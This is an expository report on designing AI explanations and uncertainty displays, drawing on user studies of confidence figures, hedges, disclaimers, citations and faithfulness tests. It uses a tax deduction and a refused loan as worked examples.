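Even a correct confidence percentage can mislead people, because they disagree about what it measures. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight users of chat assistants. Some took "85% confidence" as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that matched its source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already double-checked, so there was no need to check again. Several switched between meanings during the interview.

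Warren and colleagues then showed 5,151 people a screenshot of one chat answer about a house plant, a physics problem or the dose of a drug. Many of the screenshots included a sign of high or low confidence, such as 85% or 30%. On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 and low-confidence ones at 3.62, a tiny difference for such different messages. The participants only rated a screenshot and had nothing at stake, so people who need the answer may pay more attention to the sign. Still, designers shouldn't expect a small "30%" under a fluent paragraph to keep people from relying on it.

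The wording of the message in Zhang and colleagues' experiment is a better model than "85% confidence", because users can see from it what the system counted. For the home office, the message could be "Our tests included 200 questions like this one, and the assistant answered 180 of them correctly."

Hedges in ordinary words can also work. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested them on people answering medical questions with help from a language model. First-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but...", led people to follow fewer wrong answers and get more questions right. Impersonal hedges, such as "It's not clear, but...", had weaker effects that could have been due to chance. Some overreliance remained even with the first-person hedges.

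The choice of phrase matters more than most writers would guess. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) lists how often people relied on an answer after different openings:

| Opening | People relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm quite sure it's" | 92% |

People's reliance on an answer can differ by 40 points between "pretty sure" and "quite sure", a gap few writers would expect. If a model picks its hedges freely, people's reliance will vary for no good reason. The developer can avoid this by limiting the model to a few set phrases, testing how users understand them, and tying each one to a range of measured accuracy.

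### Saying where the doubt comes from

If the assistant says only "I'm not sure," the home-office user knows to be careful but not what to check. If a saved note conflicts with an uploaded letter from the user's employer, the assistant could say, "Your saved note says that you are self-employed, but this letter says that you are an employee. Which is right for this income?" The user can easily answer that. Similarly, a lender could write, "One credit bureau lists a missed payment in March 2026 and another does not."

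Sun and colleagues built a method, called CLUE, that writes such explanations for fact-checking. The model reads a claim and two pieces of evidence, and decides whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or does neither. CLUE first measures the model's uncertainty from the probabilities P of those three verdicts:

u = − sum over verdicts of P × log P

Probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 give an uncertainty of 0.39, while 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10 give 0.95. The maximum is 1.10, when all three are equal. CLUE then uses the network's attention weights to find pairs of passages that seem to have mattered for the verdict, and has a language model label each pair as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated. Finally, the model writes an explanation that refers to the three most important pairs.

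To test whether the explanations were faithful, the researchers inserted random words into the input. A faithful explanation should be more likely to mention a word that changed the model's uncertainty a lot. With ordinary prompting, the correlation between a word's effect on uncertainty and its mention in the explanation was between −0.03 and −0.13, so the explanations were slightly more likely to mention words that mattered less. The better version of CLUE raised the correlation to between 0.02 and 0.10, which is still close to zero.

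Twelve people also ranked three explanations for each of 40 claims, one from ordinary prompting and two from versions of CLUE. Random ranking would have put a CLUE explanation first 67% of the time. The participants put one first 73% of the time for helpfulness and 68% of the time for overall quality, so the result for overall quality is barely above chance.

The experiments used models with 9 to 14 billion parameters and did not test whether the explanations led to better decisions than a percentage or a hedge. CLUE also covers only doubts that come from the evidence supplied. It cannot identify a problem when evidence is missing, or when all the evidence agrees but is wrong. It is still worth telling users about a conflict that the software can find reliably, for example by comparing two records of the same payment. Designers cannot yet rely on general explanations of a model's uncertainty.

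### Limits belong to a particular model

Warnings about "AI" in general ignore how much models differ. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a test of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, in which a model may decline to answer. One of its measures is what the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis calls the hallucination rate. Of the questions that a model does not answer correctly, it is the share on which the model gives a wrong answer instead of declining. In October and November 2026 the firm reported these rates:

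| Model | Guessed when it did not have the right answer |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

It is tempting to read the top line as "wrong 59% of the time". But the rate leaves out every question the model got right, so it doesn't show how often the model's answers are wrong. Two invented models, each with 100 questions, show the difference:

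| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 70 | 20 |
| Wrong | 15 | 8 |
| Declined | 15 | 72 |
| Guessing rate | 15 of 30, or 50% | 8 of 80, or 10% |
| Wrong among the answers it gave | 15 of 85, or 18% | 8 of 28, or 29% |

Model B guesses far less often than model A, but its answers are more likely to be wrong. A low guessing rate doesn't show that a model is capable. In an earlier ranking by Artificial Analysis, the lowest rate, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a model too small to hold much knowledge. The most accurate model, Claude Fable 5.1, answered 67% of the questions correctly. Artificial Analysis explains that its main index accounts for both accuracy and guessing by rewarding right answers, penalising wrong ones and ignoring refusals. If each right answer adds one point and each wrong answer subtracts one, model A scores 55 and model B scores 12.

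The test measures knowledge stored in the network, so the rate may be quite different for a product that searches the web. The questions are also harder than those most people ask. In October 2026 the firm removed questions that had become too easy, so scores from before and after the change are not comparable. None of the four rates measures how often a model is wrong about home offices.

Designers can use the rate to judge how much weight to give the fact that the model answered at all. If a model usually declines when it lacks the right answer, an answer is some evidence that it has the right one. If it guesses more than half the time in those cases, users need another signal, and the interface could say, "When this model does not know a fact, it often gives an answer anyway." The developer should put the model's name and the test date beside any such statement, and replace the statement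 when the model changes.

### Turning a disclaimer into a limit

Many chat products print the same warning under every answer. Microsoft's collection of design examples includes one from Hugging Chat, "Generated content may be inaccurate or false". This doesn't help users decide which answers to doubt, because it applies equally to all of them.

A fixed sentence can nevertheless make people more careful, as Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, discovered. They gave 400 people two hard logic questions from the American law school admission test and two photographs of jars of beans to count. People answered, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. Some of them saw a disclaimer beginning "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem". Others saw uncertain words in red or pink. Strong red marked pieces of text to which the model had given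 a probability below about 37%. A last group got hints from which they had to work out the advised answer. On the logic questions, when the advice differed from people's first answer, they did the following:

| | Took right advice | Resisted wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 44% |
| With the disclaimer | 71% | 56% |
| With highlighted words | 52% | 62% |
| With hints only | 58% | 63% |

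Only the disclaimer improved the balance between taking right advice and taking wrong advice by a statistically significant amount. Since its wording was the same for right and wrong advice, the gain must have come from people's own thinking. That may be why it did not reliably help with the beans, since thinking harder about a photograph is of limited use. The highlights made people warier in general, and people became more confident after wrong decisions than after right ones. They also rated the highlighted advice as less accurate and less helpful.

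Bo and colleagues' disclaimer at least told people what to do. A specific limit goes further by also naming the cases in which the system fails and how often that happens. The figures below are invented:

| | General disclaimer | Specific limit |
|---|---|---|
| Refused loan | "Automated scores may contain errors." | "We sometimes record a payment against the wrong person. Last year we corrected 3 in 100 files after applicants checked them. Yours lists one missed payment, in March 2026. Please check that it is yours." |
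| Home-office answer | "AI can make mistakes. Check important information." | "The assistant did not look up this year's rate. In our tests, 1 in 12 answers about home offices was wrong, usually because of an old rate or an overlooked condition. You can check both on the IRS page about the simplified method." |

A reader can tell a general warning from a specific one by imagining it under a different output. "AI can make mistakes" would also fit under a recipe, while the sentence about the payment in March fits only this applicant's file. General warnings are probably so common because writing a specific one requires somebody to have counted the errors and looked at their causes.

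### The cost of warning too much

Users who reject a correct answer can also lose money. Suppose a self-employed user is entitled to the $750 deduction but reads that the assistant may be wrong and doesn't claim it. If their income is taxed at 24%, they lose $180. In the earlier example, an employee who wrongly claimed the deduction lost $150. A warning that deters one entitled user for every employee it stops from wrongly claiming therefore does slightly more harm than good.

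The highlights in Bo and colleagues' experiment had the same trade-off. If the results are taken at face value, the highlights made people 18 points better at resisting wrong advice and 14 points worse at taking right advice. With those effects, they would improve decisions only if the assistant were right in fewer than about 56% of its disagreements with the user. The 14-point loss could be due to chance, so the true threshold may be higher. A warning that improves decisions now can therefore make them worse as models become more accurate.

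Constant warnings also lose their effect. If an assistant gives 1,000 answers and 100 are wrong, a warning under every answer is a false alarm nine times out of ten. Users who check a few answers and find nothing wrong learn to skip the warning, which is called alarm fatigue. Bo and colleagues expect alarm fatigue to weaken fixed disclaimers like theirs, which participants saw only a few times. They suggest varying the disclaimer or showing it only where errors are frequent.

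Suppose the assistant puts a warning under only the 100 answers with the lowest confidence, and 40 of those are wrong. Two in five warnings are now justified, which makes them worth reading. But 60 of the other 900 answers are also wrong, and users may assume that an answer without a warning is safe. The interface should show a notice, perhaps when they first use the assistant, that about 7 in 100 answers without a warning are wrong.

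Making users more cautious doesn't always change what they do. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) gave 26 researchers an interface that marked unsupported claims in a language model's answers. The researchers trusted the model less than they did with ordinary citations, but relied on its text just as much, because checking it was hard work. A warning may lower people's trust without helping them if they have no easy way to act on it.

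Warren and colleagues suggest that confidence displays should lean towards caution, because trust fell further when a confident answer turned out wrong than when a doubtful one did. This protects a company's reputation, but a figure that is deliberately too low is as badly calibrated as one that is too high, and it will lead some users to reject right answers. If a mistake would have especially serious consequences, the interface can show the true figure and describe those consequences: "About 1 in 12 of these answers is wrong. If you claim a deduction you are not entitled to, you may have to repay the tax with interest."

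## Adding evidence the user can check, and arranging the whole

A user who learns that 1 in 12 answers about home offices is wrong still has to find out whether theirs is. They could work out the deduction themselves from the tax rules, but then the assistant has saved them no work. Evidence helps if it makes checking the answer easier than producing it.

### Solving and checking

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the output. In one example, an AI system says whether a maze has a path from the entrance to the exit. If the system answers only "yes", a person can either trust it or solve the maze. If it also draws the path, the person can follow the line to see whether it crosses a wall, and solve the maze only if the path fails. Fok and Weld compare this to NP-complete problems in computer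 science, where finding a solution can take an enormous number of steps but checking one is quick.

A rationale alone, such as "yes, because the corridors near the exit are mostly open", doesn't help the person check the answer. Even if it accurately describes how the system decided, they would still have to solve the maze themselves.

An explanation's format doesn't determine whether it helps the user check the output. Fok and Weld describe a system that wrongly rates a film review as positive and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects. The highlights look reasonable, but the review ends in disappointment, and a user has to read all of it to notice the mistake. Highlighting works well for the question of where Einstein was born, because one sentence from a trusted source is enough to confirm the answer.

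Even a poor system can help people if it gives them evidence they can check. Fok and Weld imagine someone who sorts images correctly 80% of the time and receives advice that is right only 10% of the time but is easy to verify. This person takes the advice when it passes the check and otherwise works alone, so they are right in 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 82% of cases.

That calculation leaves out the time spent checking. Suppose that a check takes v minutes and catches every error, that redoing the task takes r minutes, and that the output is right with probability a. Someone who checks first and redoes only the failures spends v + (1 − a) × r minutes on average, which is less than r only if

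v < a × r

If working out the deduction takes 20 minutes and the assistant is right 90% of the time, checking its answer saves time on average if the check takes less than 18 minutes. If the assistant is right 10% of the time, the check has to take less than 2 minutes.

Checks often work in one direction only. If a path drawn through a maze crosses a wall, the path is wrong, but the maze may still have a way through. Microsoft's collection of design examples includes a list of 18 words meant to be in alphabetical order, with the critique that "evolve" should come after "estimate". Comparing those two words is enough to show that the list is wrong, but confirming that a list is right means checking all of it.

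### How well the argument holds

Fok and Weld tested their argument against 29 decision tasks from earlier studies. In 21 of them, people given explanations did not outperform both people working alone and the AI system alone. In three more they did, but so did people given only the system's answer and its confidence. The remaining five were clear successes, and they were the only tasks where Fok and Weld judged that the explanation let people verify the answer.

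The match is less impressive than it looks, because they made those judgements after the results were public. They put two studies of multiple-choice questions about long texts in opposite groups, one that used written rationales and one that used interactive ones. Someone who didn't know the results might have sorted them differently.

The argument also applies only to people deciding whether to accept a recommendation. The refused applicant has no such choice and can verify only the record behind the prediction. This check also works in only one direction, since a correct record doesn't show that the refusal was right.

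Fok and Weld consider faithfulness largely irrelevant to a single decision, because an argument that people can check is useful however the system reached its answer. This is true of "150 × 5 = 750" but not of the loan, where a false causal reason would lead the applicant to check the wrong record.

### Sources that few people open

In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers. The experiment also tested the effect of adding sources. Some answers came with three clickable links, which the researchers had found to be real, relevant and mostly accurate. The table shows how often people's final answers were right.

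| What people saw | Assistant right | Assistant wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Sources without an explanation protected people best from wrong answers. On these figures, showing both sources and an explanation gives more correct decisions overall than showing sources alone once the assistant is right more than about 57% of the time. For a designer whose assistant already gives explanations, the useful comparison is between the second row and the last. Adding sources to an explanation improved results in both columns, so the gain did not come from people simply deferring more to the assistant.

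People opened at least one source in only about a quarter of the cases where they could, and 189 of the 308 participants never opened any. When the assistant was wrong, those who opened a source gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. Careful people probably open more sources, so the effect of opening them may be smaller than this gap suggests. Participants also wrote that the mere presence of links made an answer more credible, which is a danger if the links are bad.

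Outside experiments, people seem to open sources even less. Pew Research Center analysed the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025 and found that they very rarely clicked on the sources in Google's AI summaries. TechSpot's *Google's AI Overviews cut link clicks by almost 50%* gives the rate as 1%. In a survey from a publishers' association, whose members lose money when people don't click, one in four British ChatGPT users said they click through to links (Reeves, 2026, *Unreliable AI answers are ‘good enough’ for most users of platforms*). Skipping the sources is sometimes sensible, since nobody needs to verify the answer to an idle question. But in the experiment with hedged medical answers, where more was at stake, the rate was still only about 7%, according to *Show me the evidence*.

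Kim and colleagues also found that users can sometimes check an answer without clicking a link. Three of their twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One answered "yes" to whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People gave the right answer 30.3% of the time after contradictory explanations, compared with 16.7% after consistent ones, though about 70% still went along with the contradictory answers. The improvement fits Fok and Weld's argument, because a reader can catch the error by dividing one figure by the other.

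### Putting the evidence on the same screen

*Show me the evidence*, which Sun's thesis reprints, removed most of the effort of opening a source. Its 208 participants each saw eight claims, each with an AI system's verdict, the system's certainty and two boxes that opened to show the evidence. They could use the verdict or choose "do more research". One group also read an explanation of the verdict, another read an explanation of the system's uncertainty, and a third saw only the verdict and certainty restated in words.

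This time, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people opened none. Participants used the verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% when it was wrong. The type of explanation made no significant difference to either figure, but it did affect how much people read. In the group without a real explanation, 83% opened all the evidence, compared with 55% and 57% in the other two. People apparently treated an explanation as a partial substitute for the documents.

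Everybody in this experiment had access to the evidence, so it can't show how much the evidence helped. Participants could also choose "Do more research" without having to do any. The experiment does show that people will read evidence that is short and already in front of them. They still wanted to know who had written it, but the researchers had removed the names of the sources. Some participants judged reliability by whether a text contained statistics, even though anyone can add statistics to a text.

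The order of the evidence also matters. *User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification* (2026) compared evidence ranked by a language model with a set of sentences the model had selected. With ranked evidence, people successfully verified 94% of claims after reading an average of 2.5 sentences. With the selected set, they successfully verified 74% after reading an average of 3.9.

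More detailed evidence may not help users if it makes checking harder. PaperTrail, the interface that Martin-Boyle and colleagues tested on 26 NASA researchers, splits an answer into separate claims and matches each to a claim in a scientific paper. It also lists relevant claims that appear in the papers but not in the answer. The comparison interface showed the source text behind each sentence. Participants had about 20 minutes to correct a draft written by a language model, using four papers of 11 to 16 pages.

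PaperTrail lowered the researchers' trust in the model but not their reliance on its text. They also found it harder to use, rating it 4.48 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.05 for the other interface. More than half mentioned the time limit, and others complained of slow responses and a cluttered screen.

This exposes a gap in Fok and Weld's argument. Even when checking an output takes much less effort than redoing the task, people may not check, because they can accept the output with no effort at that moment. The NASA researchers had no stake in the draft, and even someone filing a tax return, who does have a stake, may not think about the consequences of an error until a letter arrives. The designer therefore has to make the check easy in absolute terms, preferably a few seconds of reading.

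### How citations fail

A citation can make an answer look checked when nobody has checked it. Kim and colleagues cite research that found popular products giving answers with invented sources and with statements that the cited source didn't support. Martin-Boyle and colleagues also describe links too coarse to show which claim they support, and answers that combine several sources wrongly. The table applies these failures, and one more, to the home-office answer.

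| Failure | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The source doesn't exist | A link to an IRS page that the model made up | Have software open every link before showing it |
| The source doesn't support the claim | A link to an IRS page about vehicle costs | Show the passage itself, and have software compare it word for word with the page |
| The link is too coarse | One link after a paragraph with four claims | Give each claim its own link |
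| The answer combines sources wrongly | The rate from one year and the conditions from another | Show the date of each source |
| The passage leaves out a condition | The $5 rate without the rule that excludes employees | Show the conditions beside the rate |

Software can handle the first row and much of the second. It can confirm that a passage appears on a page, but deciding whether the passage supports the claim takes judgement, and a second language model can get that wrong too. The last row is the hardest, because the citation is accurate and the user has no reason to suspect that anything is missing. PaperTrail addresses this by listing omitted claims, although the list can have gaps. In one test, its method for extracting claims found 88% of those that human annotators had marked.

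### Arranging the parts

Adding evidence gives the designer more material than anyone will read, so a common solution is to arrange it in layers. *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a set of guidelines from the German business software company SAP, describes three levels of explanation. The first is a label showing that the output comes from AI. The second is a summary of the main reasons, with three to five factors and no more than three short sentences. The third is a detailed page for experts and high-risk cases. This is one company's practice and doesn't prove that layers improve decisions. The small experiment on the property recommendation tool gives some support, since people wrote better critiques when they could open the detail in steps.

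The low click rates suggest that the visible layer should include any sentence that could prevent a mistake by a user who opens nothing else. That includes the condition about self-employment and the record that decided the refusal. The points for each factor, the full list of facts and the general account of the system can usually go behind a link, because people look for them after they have found a reason to investigate. The people affected must be able to open that link. SAP advises against giving ordinary business users access to the third level, which may suit an office that ranks suppliers but would keep a refused applicant from seeing their own data.

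The result should come first, together with any condition it depends on, because some people will read nothing else. The evidence should come next, before any supporting prose, with the most decisive piece first. Kim and colleagues suggest placing sources above explanations, though they did not test this, and the drop from 83% to about 56% in *Show me the evidence* is consistent with their suggestion. The user's options for acting on the output should come last, when the user knows enough to choose.

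In its principles, SAP tells designers not to hide gaps in a tool's knowledge. Designers should also put each limit next to the claim it qualifies, as with a condition. If the rate may be out of date, the warning should follow the rate, because at the foot of the screen it would seem to apply to everything.

SAP's three sentences are a reasonable default length. Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations raised people's confidence without improving their judgement, so any sentence the user can't act on probably does some harm. Explaining a refusal may take six or seven sentences because the applicant has several options.

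High stakes justify more evidence and an easier way to reach a person, but rarely more prose. For a rough budget, a link to the IRS page is enough. For a tax return, the interface should show the passage already open, with the date the software fetched it. The same applies when a mistake is hard to reverse or unlikely to be noticed. However, extra material can make an interface harder to use, as it did in PaperTrail.

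### Two finished explanations

The first column of each table, read from top to bottom, is the complete text the user sees. The details of the records and tests are invented, and the lender would still have to add anything the law requires.

For the refused applicant:

| Sentence | Kind | What it lets the applicant do |
|---|---|---|
| "We refused your application because you scored 470 and we require 500." | Output, with the lender's policy | See how close the decision was |
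| "Without the missed payment on your file, you would have scored 510 and we would have approved the loan." | Causal reason | Know which record to check first |
| "The record: credit card payment of €85, due 14 March 2026, reported as missed by your card company." | Evidence | Compare it with a bank statement |
| "We sometimes record a payment against the wrong person, and last year we corrected 3 in 100 files after applicants checked them." | Stated limit | Judge whether checking is worth the trouble |
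| "We counted your car loan in full, so if you owe only part of it, send us the agreement and we will score you again." | Assumption | Supply a fact that the lender lacks |
| "If all our information is correct, you would reach 500 under our current rules by reducing your yearly debt payments from €15,960 to €12,160." | Causal reason, as a counterfactual | Plan a new application |
| "To correct a record or have a person review this decision, write to our credit review team." | Contact, outside the five kinds | Contest the decision |

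A link below the text would open the full list of facts, with each factor's influence and reference point. The text leaves out how often people with this score repay because the applicant can't do anything with that figure. A loan officer could use it, and would need a different text. The sixth sentence suggests lowering debts rather than raising income because most people have more control over their debts, though the applicant may still be unable to cut payments by €3,800 a year.

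The last column shows a worse version of the answer to the home-office user. In the better version, the software has opened the IRS page, so the error rate is below the 1 in 12 for answers without a search.

| Sentence | Kind | What it lets the user do | Worse version |
|---|---|---|---|
| "If you are self-employed and use the room regularly and only for business, you can deduct $750 on your US federal return under the simplified method." | Assumption and output | Stop here if the condition is false | "Good news! You can deduct $750 for your home office." |
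| "150 square feet × $5 = $750." | Evidence | Check the size and the multiplication | "I worked this out by carefully applying the tax rules to your situation." |
| "The $5 rate is in the IRS passage below, which the software opened today." | Evidence | Check the rate without searching | "Source: the IRS website." |
| "You cannot deduct more than the business earned from using the room, after expenses, and the assistant does not know that figure." | Assumption | Compare $750 with their own accounts | "Many small businesses like this method because it saves paperwork." |
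| "In our tests, 1 in 20 answers like this was wrong, usually because of an overlooked condition, so read the conditions in the passage before you file." | Stated limit | Look for the likeliest error | "AI can make mistakes. Check important information." |
| "A share of your actual home costs may come to more, and you can enter those costs to compare." | Assumption about the user's goal | Ask again with more facts | "Would you like to hear about other deductions?" |

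The better version contains no causal reason, because the user can check the figure without one.

The worse version is about half as long and more pleasant to read, and it gives a self-employed user the right figure. But its second sentence is an after-the-fact justification presented as a report, and it cites an entire website as its source. An employee who asked the same question could receive the same six sentences and would have no more reason to doubt the $750 than a self-employed user would.

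## Testing whether an explanation is true and whether it helps

A well-written home-office answer can still fail. Employees might skip the opening condition, or a causal reason might describe something the system never did. The designer should first test whether the explanation is faithful, meaning that it correctly describes how the system produced the output, and then test whether it helps users. The faithfulness test needs few users or none, and measuring how people respond to a false claim is pointless. The test applies only to claims about how the output arose, so for "150 × 5 = 750" somebody only has to check the multiplication.

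### Changing the input

Changing a cause named in an explanation should change the output. If the explanation is meant to be complete, changing anything it leaves out should make no difference. The table shows the results of both checks for two explanations of the refused loan, one of which is false.

| Explanation | Change what it names | Change what it leaves out | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You recently changed jobs." | With the old job, the score is still 470 | Without the missed payment, the score is 510 | False |
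| "You missed a payment." | Without it, the score is 510 | With a debt ratio of 32%, the score is 500 | True but incomplete |

The second explanation is acceptable as long as the lender doesn't call the missed payment the only reason. The check can also reject a true explanation when causes work together, as two missed payments can. The tester should therefore also change likely causes in pairs.

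A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so the tester has to compare how often an answer appears before and after changing the prompt. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, automated this for ordinary conversations. In one of them, a user asked Google's Gemma-3-27B to explain a program containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The function returns one of "max" consecutive whole numbers starting at "min", so randomNum(10, 2) gives a number from 2 to 11. Gemma's explanation usually gave the range as 2 to 9. A second language model, acting as investigator, proposed that the names "max" and "min" caused the mistake, and renamed them "a" and "b". The mistake then appeared in 1 of 30 answers, down from 26 of 30.

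A full investigation makes 5 to 15 such edits and costs about $1 to $2. Karvonen and colleagues counted an edit as changing the behaviour if its frequency moved by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if the frequency moved by at most 15. They excluded results in between, edits that changed several things at once, and behaviour that shifted for no apparent reason, such as a story's heroine becoming Anna instead of Sarah after a small rewording. A team testing a chat assistant could adopt the same rules.

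### Predicting the output on new cases

Simulatability is the degree to which an explanation helps somebody predict what the system will do. Mayne and colleagues tested self-explanations for it by having observers predict the output for a slightly changed case, first without the explanation and then with it. The same test works for a scoring model.

Suppose observers correctly predict 70 of 100 new loan decisions without an explanation and 85 with the lender's account of its three factors. The account removes 15 of the 30 errors, a gain of 50% by the formula from that experiment. With the false explanation about changing jobs, they predict only 62 correctly, a gain of −27%.

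The result of a test can depend on which new cases are chosen. Mayne and colleagues warn against changing only one fact at a time, which misses combinations, and against inserting random words, which creates cases that never occur. Cases too distant from the original are also a problem because they test knowledge outside the explanation. Suppose a model's explanation is that a hummingbird outweighs a pea. This isn't enough to predict the model's answer when asked whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, because the explanation doesn't cover the weight of dollar bills.

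The kind of explanation matters too. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, asked three small models questions about Wikipedia passages, and had another language model predict their answers to further questions about the same passages. They measured how much each kind of explanation raised the share of exactly correct predictions:

| Explanation | Gain in percentage points |
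|---|---|
| Reasoning text written before the answer | 18 to 24 |
| The most influential sentence, quoted | 10 to 17 |
| After-the-fact explanation by the same model | 3 to 4 |
| Influential evidence, rewritten as one fluent sentence | about 2 |
| The most influential word | −1 to 1 |

The fourth row is a reason for concern about having a language model polish its explanations, since the smoother wording lost most of the useful information. The first row calls for caution because one model's reasoning text raised correct predictions of its own answers by 24 points and of the other models' answers by 18 points on average. Most of the benefit therefore came from information about the passage and the question, which would help predict any competent model's answers.

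Results are worse when the behaviour is less clear-cut. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to explain surprising behaviour they had collected, and the explanations helped weak observers but misled strong ones with confident, specific claims that were often wrong. Three tools that read a model's internal activity didn't improve predictions. Karvonen and colleagues also cite a training method by Hase and Potts that gained 35 points on questions with planted hints but only 2 points on more general questions. Success in a hint experiment is therefore weak evidence that a method will work in ordinary use.

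### People gain less than models do

Most of these tests use language models as observers because the models are cheap. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) also tested 28 people, who predicted GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. With GPT-4's explanations, people's confidence in their predictions rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, a change small enough to be due to chance. Explanations from GPT-4 and two other models raised a weaker model observer's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and a stronger one's by about 15.

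On the questions that people answered, the model observer agreed with them only about 60% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance. Gains measured with model observers, including those that Mayne and colleagues found, may therefore be much larger than a human reader's. Such gains still show that the text contains usable information.

People's comments suggest that explanations helped when they stated a rule that also covered the new question, and did harm when a vivid but irrelevant detail led people to abandon a correct guess. A team testing its own explanations should try at least some of them on people, and ask them to make a prediction rather than say whether the explanation was clear.

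### What to measure when testing whether it helps

A faithful explanation may still not improve users' decisions. Users can like an explanation and trust the system more while making worse decisions, so asking them only about liking and trust, as many teams would, doesn't show whether the explanation helps. In the property recommendation experiment, people preferred the less useful version. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) recommends measuring objective performance and recovery from errors as well as confidence and trust.

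Three measures cover most of what a team needs:

- Acceptance of right outputs (R) is the share of right outputs that people accept. Higher is better.
- Acceptance of wrong outputs (W) is the share of wrong outputs that people accept. Lower is better.
- Overall accuracy is the share of all outputs that people judge correctly.

If the system is right with probability a, they are linked by

accuracy = a × R + (1 − a) × (1 − W)

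A team should report separately how often people accept right outputs (R) and how often they accept wrong ones (W), because a single accuracy figure can hide a change in either. If both rise, the explanation may only have made people more likely to agree with the system. If R rises and W falls, people have become better at telling right outputs from wrong ones.

A refused applicant can't accept or reject the output, so the lender needs different measures. It could give volunteers realistic files, half of which contain a payment recorded against the wrong person. It would then count how many volunteers dispute the faulty records and how many dispute correct ones.

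### Controls

To separate the effect of the explanation from that of the output, the team needs a group that sees the output without any explanation. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) defines the value of an explanation as the difference between people's accuracy with it and without it.

Another group should see an empty explanation, which has the same length and appearance as the real one but gives no usable information. In the home office example, it could read, "The assistant considered the details of your question and calculated the deduction that applies." If the empty explanation works as well as the real one, people are responding to the presence of an explanation rather than its content.

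People sometimes respond to an empty explanation much as they do to a real one. In a 1978 experiment by Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, people let a stranger go ahead of them at a photocopier about as often for "because I have to make copies" as for a real reason. When the stranger had many pages to copy, the empty reason worked no better than giving no reason, so people may look harder at the content when more is at stake. In 2019, Eiband and colleagues tested a nutrition app with 30 people and found similar levels of trust with empty and real explanations.

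A team that wants to test for blind deference should make its empty explanations sound sensible, because visible nonsense can have its own effect on users. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a 60-person study by Nourani and colleagues in which meaningless explanations made it harder for users to perceive how well the system performed.

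Finally, the test must include enough wrong outputs. If the assistant is right 95% of the time and each person sees eight answers, most people won't see a mistake. Researchers often make half the outputs wrong, but the test is then less like everyday use.

### Arguments for and against an answer

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, compared the kinds of text that chat assistants commonly show. They gave high-school graduates mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants could follow an explanation but usually couldn't solve the problem themselves. Each participant judged whether the model DeepSeek R1 had answered eight problems correctly, when four of its answers were right and four were wrong. Participants received $3, plus 25 cents for each correct judgement.

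The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. One group saw only the answer. Another also saw R1's full reasoning text, and a third saw a summary of it. The fourth group read a one-sided justification, in which a different model argued that the answer was correct. The last group read a two-sided explanation with arguments for and against the answer.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference in points | Accepted answers that were wrong | Explanations rated helpful |
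|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 | 47.3% | |
| Reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 | 41.9% | 56.5% |
| Reasoning summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 | 43.6% | 64.0% |
| One-sided justification | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 | 43.9% | 83.0% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 40.9% | 72.4% |

The last column, which shows how people rated each text for helping them understand how the AI had reached its answer, is the best evidence in the study against satisfaction ratings. People gave the highest rating to the one-sided justification, although it came from a model that had not produced the answer. They gave the lowest to the text R1 wrote while working out its answer. When people found the reasoning text helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly. When they did not, they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly.

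In Palod and colleagues' study, reasoning text helped people tell right answers from wrong ones as well as the two-sided explanation did. It raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. Summaries also helped, raising acceptance of right answers and lowering acceptance of wrong ones. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that only the two-sided explanation helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, and that reasoning text and one-sided justifications were persuasive without being informative.

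The paper also states that reasoning text and one-sided justifications increased "false trust", its name for the share of accepted answers that were wrong. But that share was highest in the group that saw no explanation. The paper notes this in a footnote and attributes it to people's limited knowledge of the subject. Only the one-sided justification made people accept more wrong answers than the answer alone did.

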